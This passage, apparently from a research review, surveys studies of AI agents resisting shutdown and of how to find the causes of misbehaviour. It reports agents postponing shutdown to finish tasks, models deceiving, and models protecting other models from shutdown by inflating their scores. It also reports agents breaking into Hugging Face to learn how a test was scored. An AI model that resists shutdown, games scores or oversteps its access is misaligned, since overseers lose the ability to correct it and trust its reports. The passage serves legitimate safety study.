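Without the check, Fable 5 looks much more resistant to shutdown than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake requests, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. With the check available, Fable 5 stopped every time. Researchers who count only refusals could therefore mistake caution about the sender for resistance to shutdown.

Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. Kimi K3 confirmed one request as genuine but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent put the task first, and in 8% it described the work as nearly finished. In a further 18.5%, the agent agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but gave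 the command for postponing. Those cases look more like confusion about the commands than reluctance to stop.

The kind of request also mattered. Agents were most likely to stop when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. This fits the opportunity-cost explanation, because an agent gives up nothing by leaving cancelled work unfinished. But in the earlier runs without a signature check, agents resisted least when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt.

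This research covers more tasks and newer models than the maths test, but it still doesn't involve serious harm. It also measures only how an agent responds to a request it has already received, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Working out why an agent did something

When an action could have several causes, researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which describes more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 environments. The researchers switched 12 features of each situation on and off. They classed six features, such as a threat to the agent's continued operation, as strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The other six included the date of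 the scenario and instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of.

Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. The two most influential were giving the agent a goal and implying that the people involved wanted something else. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, so a rate of 4% would rise to about 6%. More capable models seemed more sensitive to a conflict of goals, but the strategic features as a group didn't become more important as capability increased.

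UK AISI takes this as partial support for the view that earlier incidents reflected real misalignment. It acknowledges that a different choice of features could have changed the even split. A conflict of goals makes an agent delete more messages, but this finding doesn't establish why. The agent might be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict might draw attention to the option of deleting them.

Researchers have begun to treat finding the causes of worrying behaviour as a separate problem. *Model Incrimination* notes that confusion can lead to the same worrying action as bad intent, and it offers six environments for practising telling the two apart. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues warn that conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce behaviour that looks interesting but only reflects the test. *Instrumental Choices*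 adopted their design principles.

In *Why did my model do that?*, investigators traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to an unexpected cause, the model's tendency to stay consistent with what had come before. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reverses a model's role to look for contradictions in its decisions about whether one piece of software should replace another. If the model favours keeping the old software when it plays the old software, but replacing it when it plays the new one, the merits of the two programs can't explain both answers.

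Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, cites findings that models protect other models from shutdown, for example by inflating their scores, often without any explicit incentive. The agent's own task doesn't explain this behaviour unless the other model's survival helps with that task, because otherwise allowing the shutdown shouldn't make the task any harder.

It is also unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking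 positive results. But they also point out that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to run responsibly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, which makes the break-in an example of agents causing harm in pursuit of a score.
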